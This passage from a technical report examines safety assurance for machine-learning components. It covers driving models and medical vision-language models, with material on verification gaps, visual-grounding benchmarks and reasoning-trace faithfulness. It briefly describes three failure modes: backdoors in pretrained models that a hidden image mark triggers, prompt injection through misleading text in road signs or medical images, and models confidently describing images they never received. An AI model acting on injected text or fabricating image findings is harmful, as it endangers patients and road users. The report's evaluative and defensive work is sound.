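The team generated all its images in the simulator, in 4,928 scenarios with a person and 100 with a geometric shape such as a cone. It also divided the eight simulated people between the datasets. The detection model trained on two men and a woman, while the verification data contained a different woman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model carried out the verification, with these results:

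| Requirement | Detection model alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Average at most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Limit how often the model misses a pedestrian at least twice in five consecutive images, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detection model alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved this problem but also rejected real people, which raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it continues to ignore it, so a single wrong rejection could prevent it from braking for a pedestrian.

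The last row of the table shows how a requirement can change between documents. The written version requires 99% of five-image sequences to have no more than one miss, which allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the test results apply a limit of 3%. The complete component fails on 2.3% of sequences, so it passes the test without meeting the written requirement.

For the system tests, the team selected 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations of factors such as distance, speed and direction, so that every pair of values was included. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both collisions count as passes because the test required SMIRK only to start braking.

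Borg and colleagues record several remaining weaknesses in SMIRK. With the anomaly detector, it found only 78% of people who were partly outside the picture. The detector was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. SMIRK also missed about a quarter of the images of children more than 80 metres away, although the requirements don't cover that distance. The simulated scenes barely varied except for moving clouds, and everyone in them had the same radar signature, so the results are weak evidence of how SMIRK would perform on real roads.

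The SMIRK project took two years and produced the 34 documents, datasets and other items that AMLAS prescribes, for a detection model with about 7.5 million parameters. Alpamayo 2 Super has roughly 4,500 times as many. Parameter count does not determine the amount of assurance work, but the comparison understates the difference because SMIRK only has to decide whether one object on an empty road is a pedestrian. Its team also trained the detection model from scratch and could account for every training image.

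### Extending the method to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards or penalties. It has no fixed training set, because its actions determine what it encounters next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS to this kind of training.

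Most stages stay the same, but in data management, a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three datasets. The four data properties apply largely to the simulator, which must reproduce the vehicle's real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and give the agent the kind of input it will receive in use (relevance). Balance depends on the training plan, which should make the agent explore widely and revisit situations where necessary.

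The researchers demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle, which must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal in 60.2% of missions, hit the obstacle in 7.6%, and spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team's 500 general trials gave similar results.

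The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the researchers advise returning to the data management stage. Without these trials, the vehicle would have moved on to deployment. The drop in the success rate could be due to chance, but the increase in unsafe time is less easily explained that way.

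Even the general trials do not show that the vehicle met the time limit. The limit applies to each mission, but the reported results are only averages. If half the missions took 5 steps and half took 25, the average would be 15, but half the missions would break the limit.

AMLAS-RL is relevant to VLAs because developers can also train a driving model by letting it act in a simulator. It shows that AMLAS can accommodate a large change in how a model learns. In AMLAS-RL, however, the vehicle's developers designed the training themselves, whereas a company that adapts a foundation model starts with a model that another company has already trained.

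### A VLM at the crossing

A car maker that adapts a pretrained VLA for the crossing has difficulty at each AMLAS stage, starting with scoping. SMIRK's team gave pedestrian detection its own requirement, but engineers cannot easily do this when one model may both detect the pedestrian and plan the path. Imrie and colleagues observe that the more of a system a learned controller controls, the more its requirements overlap with those of the whole system. The engineers can still require the car to slow down near the van, but they could not tell from a failure whether the model missed the pedestrian or detected her and planned badly.

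At the requirements stage, free text is harder to score than a box around a pedestrian. Software can calculate how far two boxes overlap, but developers need a rule for deciding what a draft radiology report means. "A thin rim of air at the left apex" describes a pneumothorax without using the word, while "pneumothorax cannot be excluded" could be scored as either reporting or not reporting one. Developers may use a second language model to interpret the drafts. If the drafting model misses 10 of 1,000 pneumothoraces and the second model misreads 2% of the drafts, the roughly 20 scoring errors outnumber the 10 misses that the developers want to measure.

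A requirement on the car's path avoids this problem, but it does not make the reasoning trace usable as safety evidence.

Data management causes the most serious trouble, because the car maker can apply the four data properties to its own driving images but not to pretraining data that it cannot inspect:

- **Relevance:** A strict rule that every image must match the car's camera position would exclude most photographs from the web. Yet developers use a pretrained model precisely because it has learned from such a broad range of images. They would need a different test of relevance, and AMLAS does not supply one.
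- **Completeness:** The pretraining data may include a million half-hidden pedestrians or very few. The car maker can add its own examples but does not know which gaps it has to fill.
- **Accuracy:** A web caption may describe a street without mentioning the person behind the van. In radiology, a report may compare an X-ray with an earlier one that is missing from the training data, and a model can learn from this to write about changes it has not seen.
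- **Balance:** The imbalance in DeepMind's kidney data came to light because researchers could count the men and women. Nobody outside the supplier can do the same with undisclosed data.

During model learning, developers have to choose prompts as well as train the model. SMIRK's team set a confidence threshold of 0.448, above which the model reports a pedestrian, and could plot how its errors changed as the threshold moved. Prompts don't vary along a scale like this, so developers can find out only by trying whether changing "describe this X-ray" to "list the urgent findings" alters how often a small pneumothorax appears in the draft. They can keep the hospital's prompt constant and record it in the development log with the model's weights, but a car's navigation instructions have to vary.

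Verification requires test images that had no influence on the model. SMIRK's verification team could keep images of the child and the construction worker out of training, but a car maker cannot remove images from a foundation model's pretraining data, which may include public test images. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test X-rays were in the pretraining data, and the model is right on 99% of those but only 90% of the others. It scores 92.7% overall, which overstates how well it will do on new patients. Newly collected private images reduce this problem if the test excludes patients whose earlier X-rays were in the training data.

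Before deployment, the car maker may have to compress the model to fit the vehicle's computer. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, which alone need 68 gigabytes at two bytes each. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to 17 gigabytes but could change the model's output. Developers can instead remove parts of the model or train a smaller one to imitate it. Kim and colleagues found that the trace and the path often depend most on different units, so a compressed model could write equally good traces but drive worse.

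Verification results for the original model do not automatically apply to the compressed one. AMLAS lets developers return to earlier stages if the hardware is unsuitable, but they must then repeat the verification on the version that will run in the car. They can avoid verifying the model twice by compressing it early.

### Assuring a model that someone else trained

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the suitability of safety cases for general-purpose AI remains contested. For a pretrained VLM, the objection to lifecycle assurance runs as follows:

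1. Lifecycle assurance justifies confidence in a model partly by showing how its developers built it.
2. A company that buys a pretrained model cannot inspect how its developers built it.
3. Therefore, the company cannot justify confidence in the model through lifecycle assurance.

The second premise is true of many foundation models, although some suppliers disclose more than others. The conclusion is too strong, because development records are only part of the evidence. In AMLAS, verification supports the claim that the model meets its requirements, while the data and learning records add confidence that it will also meet them beyond the test images. Without the pretraining records, the verification results are still evidence, but the argument depends on them more. How much this matters depends on how well the tests represent real use, and they may poorly represent rare situations such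 as the half-hidden pedestrian.

Developers can respond to the objection in several ways, and each leaves something unproved.

#### Treating the model as a bought-in component

Car makers already rely on parts and software from other companies. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) compares adapting an existing model to reusing a software component. Evidence about the original model may still apply in the new product if the assumptions behind that evidence hold there, but the model's faults can carry over too.

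*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) makes a similar point about security. Developers of two products that use the same pretrained model can share assumptions about how its producer made it, as long as the justification is up to date. They have to assess the consequences of a fault separately for each product, because a fault that mislabels a holiday photograph in one could make a car drive past a pedestrian in another.

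Foundation models are least comparable to other components when they lack a specification. A brake valve supplier states the pressures at which the valve works, so the car maker can check that its car stays within them. If a foundation model's supplier does not address partly hidden pedestrians, the car maker has no assumption to check and no evidence to reuse for that case.

#### Assuring only the adapted system

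The developer can instead apply AMLAS from the point where it takes over the model. The developer then sets data requirements for its own training images, records how it adapted the model and verifies the adapted model. This is practical because the adapted model is the one that can injure someone.

Testing may not reveal everything a model has retained from pretraining. The survey *Machine learning and deep learning* (2021) warns that pretrained models may contain backdoors, which make a model misclassify images that contain a hidden trigger. If a small mark in the corner of an X-ray made the model write "no pneumothorax", the developer could test 10,000 X-rays without the mark and find nothing wrong. The tests could also miss an accidental association, for example with a particular brand of chest drain, if the test X-rays did not include that brand.

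#### Obtaining evidence from the supplier

A supplier could disclose how it filtered its data and which public test sets it excluded from training, in addition to the information the FDA proposes for its master files.

*A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) proposes scoring models by how well people can trace the contributions behind them. In its example, a well-documented model from another company may score better than a poorly documented in-house one after some years, because knowledge within the company fades. A manufacturer may therefore not always find its own models easier to assure. If the engineers who chose the training images have left and kept no log, a car maker may know as little about its own model as about a purchased one.

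Good records still cannot prove that the model is safe, because they show what it could have learned but not what it did learn. Even if a supplier confirms that its data include 50,000 images of people behind vehicles, the model could still miss the pedestrian at the crossing. The supplier may not know the data well, since nobody can look through billions of images individually.

#### Compensating with testing and architecture

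The remaining option is to rely less on the model's history. The car maker can run many more tests in which the car approaches half-hidden pedestrians, and add a separate radar-based braking system. AMLAS supports adding such a backup, because one without machine learning can reduce the requirements placed on the model at the scoping stage.

The benefit depends on whether the two systems fail in the same situations. Suppose the VLA fails to slow down in one in 100 approaches, and the radar system fails to brake in one in 50. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together in one in 5,000 approaches. But the van can block the radar as well as the camera. If the radar system fails in half of the approaches where the VLA fails, both fail in one in 200, which is 25 times as often as the car maker would calculate by assuming independence. To detect this, the car maker has to test both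 systems together in situations that are difficult for the VLA.

A backup also protects only against the hazards it was built for. In radiology, a separate pneumothorax detector could flag a draft report that wrongly reads "no pneumothorax", but it would not flag a nonexistent fracture described in the same draft. The developer could add more detectors, but each needs its own requirements, data and verification, and together they still cover only the findings someone thought to check.

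## Whether the output depends on the image

A manufacturer's tests of a model it has bought are misleading if the model can pass them without using the images. At the hypothetical hospital, where 100 of 10,000 emergency X-rays show a pneumothorax, a model that writes "no pneumothorax" in every draft report would be right about this finding 99% of the time, even if it were given blank images instead.

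Visual grounding means that an output depends on the relevant content of the image. For a small pneumothorax, that content may be little more than a thin line. A model that reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects a chest drain depends on the image, but on the wrong part of it, so it will miss untreated patients.

An answer that is grounded in the image can still be wrong if, for example, the model detects the pleural line of a pneumothorax but mistakes it for a skin fold. Grounding also differs from knowledge, because a model may be able to explain what a pneumothorax looks like, or why cars should slow down near parked vans, without being able to find a pneumothorax or a parked van in an image. Drawing a box around an object is also different from grounding, because a model can place the box correctly and still base its answer on something else.

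### Changing the image and keeping the question

A counterfactual test measures grounding by changing the image and keeping the question the same. Replacing the image with a plain grey one, or removing it, shows how well the model does from the question alone. Replacing it with another image from the same test set, often called a shuffled image, shows whether the model responds to a particular patient's chest X-ray, for example, or to chest X-rays in general. The most demanding replacement is a hard negative, an image that closely resembles the original but has a different correct answer.

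Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use blank and shuffled images to test medical models. Let $y_i$ be the correct answer to question $i$ and $a_i$ the model's answer. Blank-image accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without visual information:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{blank}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i^{\text{blank}} = y_i\right]$$

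Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change when the model receives a different image:

$$\text{IS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i^{\text{real}} \neq a_i^{\text{shuffled}}\right]$$

The bracketed term counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Here are five invented answers to the question "Is there a pneumothorax?":

| X-ray | Correct answer | Real image | Blank image | Another patient's image |
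|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | No | No |

The model answers four of five correctly with the real images (80%) and three of five with blank ones (60%), so it keeps three quarters of its accuracy without the X-rays. Its answers for X-rays 1 and 3 change when the image is replaced with the other patient's, so its image sensitivity is two of five, or 40%.

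Neither measure has an obvious pass mark. The answer for X-ray 2 stayed the same, but the other patient may not have had a pneumothorax either, in which case "no" was correct both times. If a share $p$ of the X-rays shows a pneumothorax, the probability that two randomly chosen X-rays have different correct answers is $2p(1-p)$. A perfect model would therefore have an image sensitivity of 50% on a test set where half the patients have a pneumothorax, but only about 2% on the hospital's unselected X-rays.

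### DriveBench

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this kind for driving. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The questions cover what nearby objects are doing (perception), what they will do next (prediction), what the car should do (planning), and how the car will steer and change speed (behaviour). The benchmark has 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption such as fog or a failed camera, and fully black images that leave the model only the text.

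The 12 models date from 2023 and 2024. They are GPT-4o, two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2, Phi-3, Phi-3.5, Oryx, and two models adapted for driving, DriveLM and Dolphins. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, scored their answers and explanations. Some of the scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | Task | Clean | Corrupted (average) | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
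| GPT-4o | Planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | Prediction | 49.4 | 43.5 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | Planning | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| DriveLM | Prediction | 44.3 | 39.7 | 4.7 |
| DriveLM | Planning | 68.7 | 67.6 | 65.2 |

All three models kept most of their planning score on black images, probably because general advice such as "keep a safe distance" suits almost any scene. Such advice would earn points at the crossing whether or not the model had detected the pedestrian. The models differed much more on prediction, where Qwen2-VL 72B and DriveLM lost nearly all their points without an image and GPT-4o lost hardly any.

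The scoring rewards fluent explanations, so Xie and colleagues also counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. On perception questions, where guessing among three options would score about 33%, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. LLaVA-1.5 13B, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL 7B also stayed within three points of their clean-image scores. But LLaVA-NeXT, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B scored 20 to 37 points lower with black images, so the DriveBench results don't support the claim that VLMs in general ignore the image.

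GPT-4o scored 59.5% on black images, well above chance, so the questions must contain clues. Many questions name the camera and give the object's position in the picture. Xie and colleagues show that a model can use these details to guess how the object is moving.

#### When "going straight" is nearly always right

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from an older dataset, DriveLM-nuScenes, in which "going straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement. A model that always gives this answer would score about 78.6% even with its cameras covered. A model that used the images and answered 75% of each type of question correctly, including those about turns, would rank lower, even though only this model can recognise a turn.

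Training on data dominated by one answer strengthens a model's tendency to favour that answer, because doing so can quickly reduce its errors. Pedestrian crossings have the same imbalance. Nobody steps out on most approaches, so "continue" is usually right, but a half-hidden pedestrian is one of the rare cases where it is wrong.

Balanced accuracy prevents a model from scoring well just by repeating the most common answer. It groups questions by their correct answer, calculates accuracy for each group, and averages the results. With four possible answers, a model that always answers "going straight" gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other three, for an average of 25%. Xie and colleagues instead resampled the questions to make the answers more even, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" under every kind of corruption.

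DriveBench tests text answers, and the models it evaluated are older than Alpamayo 2 Super and XPeng's current VLA, so its scores are not failure rates for those systems. To get those rates, a developer would have to repeat the test on the current model and measure the planned path.

### Medical answers without the medical image

Zafar and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. One version had no extra medical training. Other researchers had trained the remaining two by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on text-only medical questions and the other on questions with images. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the results were:

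| Version | Real image | Blank image | Shuffled image | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 54% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
| Text-trained | 63% | 51% | 49% | 42% |
| Image-trained | 63% | 44% | 46% | 29% |

The text-trained version scored 63% with real images and 51% with blank ones, so it kept 81% of its accuracy. This is less bad than it sounds, because guessing alone could produce a similar figure. If every question had two equally likely answers, guessing would score 50%, which is 79% of 63%. The 81% therefore partly reflects how little the model gained from the real images.

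The image-trained version is more worrying because it reached the same 63%, but its answers changed less often with a different image than those of the version without extra training. Across all four benchmarks, its image sensitivity was 39.8%, down from 48.2% before training. Some shuffled images would have had the same correct answer, so Zafar and colleagues go too far in concluding that the other 60.2% of its answers ignore the image. But the three versions received the same questions, so the drop suggests that training with images made this model less responsive to them.

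Larger and newer models also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical. Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and they kept more of it on the medical benchmarks than on the general ones.

Asadi and colleagues asked models questions in 20 categories about images that were not attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With instructions typical of benchmark tests, most did so 90–100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose several kinds of nonexistent images, including chest X-rays, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but the model named a disease more often than it answered "normal".

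If a chest X-ray fails to upload, the model might still fabricate a report that describes a pneumothorax, or its absence, in the same confident language as a real reading. Ordinary code can check that the file has arrived, so drafting software should not rely on the model to do it.

### Swaps that reverse the correct answer

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) avoids the main weakness of random swaps by replacing each X-ray twice, once with another patient's X-ray that has the same correct answer and once with one that has the opposite answer. If the original shows a pneumothorax, one replacement also shows it and the other does not. A well-grounded model should keep its answer with the matching image and change it with the opposite one.

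The full test used 2,548 yes-or-no questions. For the questions about whether a finding was present, Lotfinia and colleagues took each model's correct answers and measured how many changed:

| Model | Changed with the same finding (ideal: 0%) | Changed with the opposite finding (ideal: 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
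| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed almost as often when the finding stayed the same as when it reversed, so the changes had little to do with the finding. The other three models used the images, but when an image was swapped for one with the opposite finding, they kept their original answer, which was now wrong, about half the time. A model could therefore be right about the patient with the pneumothorax but still have given the same answer if her lungs had been healthy.

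MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received no images, scored 55.3% overall, higher than both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on a subset where every finding was present, mainly because it tended to answer "yes". Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the automated systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. As a control, they covered an area of the same size elsewhere, since a black rectangle could itself disturb the model. The models were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in other correct answers. A hospital therefore could not use these models' confidence to identify answers based on the right evidence.

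### Failures of knowledge and failures of sight

A model may miss a pneumothorax because it lacks information about what one looks like, or because it fails to detect the pleural line in a particular X-ray. More medical text might help with the first problem but not the second.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, worked with three doctors to build a dataset that tries to separate the two causes. Its roughly 28,000 questions each concern a particular organ or abnormality inside a marked box, so the model needs less knowledge to work out what to look for. The researchers then measured attention, the weights with which the model combines information from different parts of its input. Their main measure compares the attention inside the box with the size of the box:

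$$\text{attention ratio} = \frac{\text{share of attention inside the box}}{\text{share of the image inside the box}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the box receives no more of the model's attention, for its size, than the rest of the image. If a box covers 5% of an X-ray and receives 10% of the attention, the ratio is 2.

Liu and colleagues tested eight medical models: LLaVA-Med, LLaVA-Tri, MedRegA, two sizes of VILA-M3 and three versions of HuatuoGPT-Vision. In all eight, as well as in the general model LLaVA-v1.5, attention matched the marked regions less well on medical images than on everyday photographs. This suggests that the models can find objects in general but struggle to do so in medical images.

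The study provides evidence that failures of visual perception are a common cause of the models' wrong answers, but it does not measure the share due to each cause. Attention is also only indirect evidence that an answer depends on a region of the image, because a region can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer. A developer would need to alter the region and test the model again.

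#### Pointing to the right place

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, tested location directly by asking models to draw a box around a named target, usually an organ. They scored 418 boxes by intersection over union, the same overlap measure that Hawkins uses for stop signs:

| Model | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.20 |
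| GPT-5.1 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.11 |
| Fixed box in the centre of every image | 0.10 |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 0.08 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 0.07 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 0.05 |

Chen and colleagues describe all the models as at or barely above the central box. This understates GPT-5.5's performance, since its average overlap is more than twice that of the central box. Despite that average, GPT-5.5 is seriously weak on small targets, such as a small pneumothorax. Its overlap was 0.056 for the smallest quarter of targets and 0.438 for the largest quarter. When the question named a side, GPT-5.1 put 75% of its boxes on the wrong side, while GPT-5.5 never did.

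Cropping an image to the relevant area can make a model's answers worse. Chen and colleagues cropped images to the correct box and tested four models on 589 questions about anatomy. GPT-5.5's accuracy on those with short, fixed answers fell from 84.8% to 66.8%, and the other three models also did worse. This is probably because the crop removes context, such as which side of the body the image shows, although the researchers did not test this separately. Cropping the image of the crossing to the pedestrian's head and shoulder could similarly remove the van and the kerb, which a model needs to judge where she is going.

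### Training and other remedies

Developers can reward a model for using the image as well as for answering correctly. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, did this with a model called CORAL, which they trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using hard negatives. For each training question, a program found a similar image with a different correct answer. The reward was

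$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct answer}] + 0.5 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{different answer on the similar image}]$$

On 400 questions, CORAL's accuracy was 6.7 percentage points higher than the original model's. The share of questions answered wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one fell from 14% to 6%. But 70% of CORAL's answers stayed the same on shuffled images, compared with 52% for the original model, so by this measure it became less sensitive to the image. One possible reason is that the second part of the reward requires only a different answer on the similar image, not a correct one.

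Another problem with the comparison is that CORAL's training data came partly from the same benchmarks as the test questions. The paper also describes its shuffled images as rearranged squares of the original, yet its figures for the three older models match those in *Beyond Accuracy*, which used a different image instead. CORAL's results on shuffled images may therefore not be comparable with those of the older models.

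Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions and draw boxes. After training on answers alone, the model stopped producing usable boxes, although its score on short, fixed answers in one benchmark rose from 64.6% to 77.1%. When about 15% of the training examples included correct boxes, that score was 78.4% and the average overlap with the correct boxes rose from 0.11 to 0.39, or 0.36 on images absent from training. When the training boxes were shuffled, the model learned to produce boxes but put them in the wrong places. Correct boxes make the output easier for a radiologist to check, but the experiment did not show that the answers depended on the regions inside the boxes.

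Liu and colleagues' remedy, VGRefine, needs no retraining. It blocks information from image regions that receive little attention in selected parts of the model. It raised HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 65.3% to 68.4%, which is some evidence that irrelevant regions were causing errors. However, if the model pays little attention to a small pneumothorax, the method could remove the evidence needed to detect it.

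All three remedies produce measurable gains, but none of the experiments tested whether fewer dangerous errors would reach a patient.

### Degraded images

Fog, darkness or a dirty lens can hide a pedestrian even when the camera is working. A model whose performance barely drops in these conditions may be robust, or it may not have been using the image much. On DriveBench's questions about the car's behaviour, people scored 69.5 with clean images and 54.1 with corrupted ones, while GPT-4o scored 45.4 and 44.3. GPT-4o also scored 50.0 with black images, so its smaller drop doesn't show that it is more robust than people.

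Xie and colleagues then mentioned the problem in the question, for example by referring to a snowy day. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 8 points in snow and 13 in darkness. Some models began to respond that the image was too poor to judge. The benchmark scores this response as a worse result, but at the crossing it would be a better reason to slow down than a confident guess.

When asked, the models could often recognise what was wrong with an image. Qwen2-VL 7B, for example, identified the type of bad weather 76.7% of the time. But the models seldom mentioned such problems unprompted, so developers cannot assume that a model will report a poor image to the car's other systems. The runtime monitors should include separate checks on image quality.

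Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, applied blur, darkness and black rectangles to street scenes. Their results show why such tests need a sound baseline. Even on clean images, CLIP failed to mention at least one type of safety-critical object in 94% of cases, SigLIP in 92% and Qwen2-VL in 72%. Blur could therefore make CLIP only slightly worse on this measure. Qwen2-VL also gave a usable answer about whether it was safe to proceed in only 4% of clean cases, so its safety results are weak evidence of the effect of degradation.

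The same scoring problem arises with X-rays too poor in quality to interpret. A test that accepts only "yes" or "no" would penalise a draft report for correctly stating that a pneumothorax cannot be ruled out.

### Misleading text in the scene

A VLM can read text in an image, which helps it follow road signs but also lets its output depend on text it should ignore. *CHAI* (2025) tested VLMs that control vehicles and drones, and found that misleading signs placed in view could change what the systems did. The tests included driving scenes and a real robotic vehicle.

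An automated car has to obey a temporary "road closed" sign, so it cannot ignore all text. It has to distinguish an official sign from an advertisement on the side of a parked van. Developers can test this by changing only the advertisement and checking that the planned path stays the same. They should also change a genuine sign and check that the path changes accordingly.

Medical images contain text too, such as letters that mark the left and right sides. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), found that text embedded in medical images could make all four general-purpose models they tested produce harmful output. An attacker would have to tamper with a hospital's images, so preventing this is partly a matter of security. But ordinary labels can also mislead a model. If a hospital prints the name of its intensive care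 unit on X-rays, for example, a model may learn to associate that name with serious findings.

### A faulty benchmark or a faulty model?

If a model scores well without the images, that may show only that the questions give away their answers. Using those clues is a sensible way to answer, and the score is not evidence of what the model would do when it needs the image.

A model can score well on a medical imaging benchmark without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier VLM they compared it with and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had learned patterns in how people or software wrote the questions, so the benchmark did not measure the ability to read X-rays.

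A model can also guess well without images and still use them when they are available. In a test by Lotfinia and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 64.3% of its correct answers without the image, yet its answers changed with the finding when the researchers swapped the X-rays. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats comparing answers with and without an image as only an indirect sign of whether the model used the image, because the output alone is not enough to tell.

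But bad questions cannot explain the results of the opposite swaps, because the question stays the same while the correct answer reverses. A model that keeps its original answer has failed to use the new image correctly. Bad questions also cannot explain why models describe images they were not given. DriveBench's black images affected models very differently on the same questions, which suggests differences between the models.

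In the CORAL paper, replacing an image with a similar but wrong one lowered the Qwen-based models' scores by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The medical questions may depend less on the image, or the models may extract less information from medical images. Both are probably true, given Asadi and colleagues' text-only model and Liu and colleagues' attention results.

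Faulty benchmarks can also produce faulty models, because rewarding correct answers to questions that contain clues trains a model to rely on the clues. Asadi and colleagues therefore call for private benchmarks without such clues and propose a method called B-Clean for fairer tests. They also warn against identifying bad questions by telling a model to guess without the image. GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess than when it answered as if the image were there, so this check would miss some of them.

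### Grounding tests as safety evidence

A safety case needs a test showing that the output changes when the hazard appears or disappears and otherwise stays the same. In a simulator, developers could run the crossing 1,000 times with the pedestrian and 1,000 times without her, keeping the van, the light and the other traffic identical. The car should slow down near the van in every run but stop only when she steps out.

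Suppose a driving model is tested 1,000 times on a scene with a pedestrian and a van, and 1,000 times on the same scene without the pedestrian. If it stops in 980 runs with her and 30 without her, the difference of 95 percentage points is strong evidence that her presence determines the decision. A second model that stops in 980 runs with her and 940 without her protects her equally well in this test, but it is mostly reacting to the van and might not stop for a pedestrian on an empty street.

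Matched medical images are harder to obtain. A hospital may have X-rays of the same patient before and after treatment for a pneumothorax, but the second image often contains a chest drain. A model could then pass the test by detecting the drain. Developers need pairs in which drains, patient position and image quality do not reveal the answer, and a text-only model for comparison. They also need enough small pneumothoraces to test them separately, because good results on large ones could hide the weakness that Chen and colleagues found with small targets.

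The test has to use the finished product's output. A yes-or-no question about a pneumothorax does not test a model that writes whole reports, because each sentence may depend on a different part of the image. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method called CLEAR for testing reports phrase by phrase. A program finds the image region that seems to match a phrase, disrupts that region and asks the same model for a new report. If "small left pneumothorax" remains after the program disrupts the left side of the chest, the phrase may not depend on the image. The test relies on the program choosing the right region, since disrupting the wrong one would leave even a phrase that does depend on the image unchanged.

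For a VLA, the test has to measure the path, not just whether the word "pedestrian" disappears from the trace.

The hazard analysis should determine the pass mark. A model that changes its answer after 54% of opposite swaps is clearly using the image, but it is nowhere near good enough to rule out a pneumothorax by itself. It is therefore easier to reject a model with grounding tests than to approve one. Lotfinia and colleagues included in their comparison a simple classifier that receives only image features, so its answers cannot come from the wording of a question. When they replaced the chest X-rays with a photograph of a cat, the classifier reported the finding in question 84% of the time.

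## Whether the stated reasoning determines the action

Testing a driving model on matched scenes takes a lot of work, and the reasoning trace seems to offer a shortcut. At the crossing, the model might write "yield to the pedestrian emerging from behind the van" and plan a path that slows down. A manufacturer could then argue as follows:

1. The trace gives a reason for slowing down, namely the pedestrian.
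2. That reason determined the path.
3. The reason is sound.
4. Therefore, the decision to slow down was sound.

Anyone can check the first premise by reading the trace, and the third by comparing the trace with the camera images and the traffic rules. The second premise is about what happened inside the model, so reading the trace cannot establish it. If the car slowed only because it was already braking, it may not slow for the next pedestrian, even if the trace looks good.

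### Faithfulness, plausibility and agreement

The second premise concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the output. Plausibility depends only on how convincing the trace is to a reader. A model trained on thousands of human explanations can write a convincing one for almost any scene.

A model's stated reasoning can agree with its planned path without determining it. The images might lead the model to write "slow down" and, separately, to plan a slower path. The two would then agree every time, but deleting the words would not change the path.

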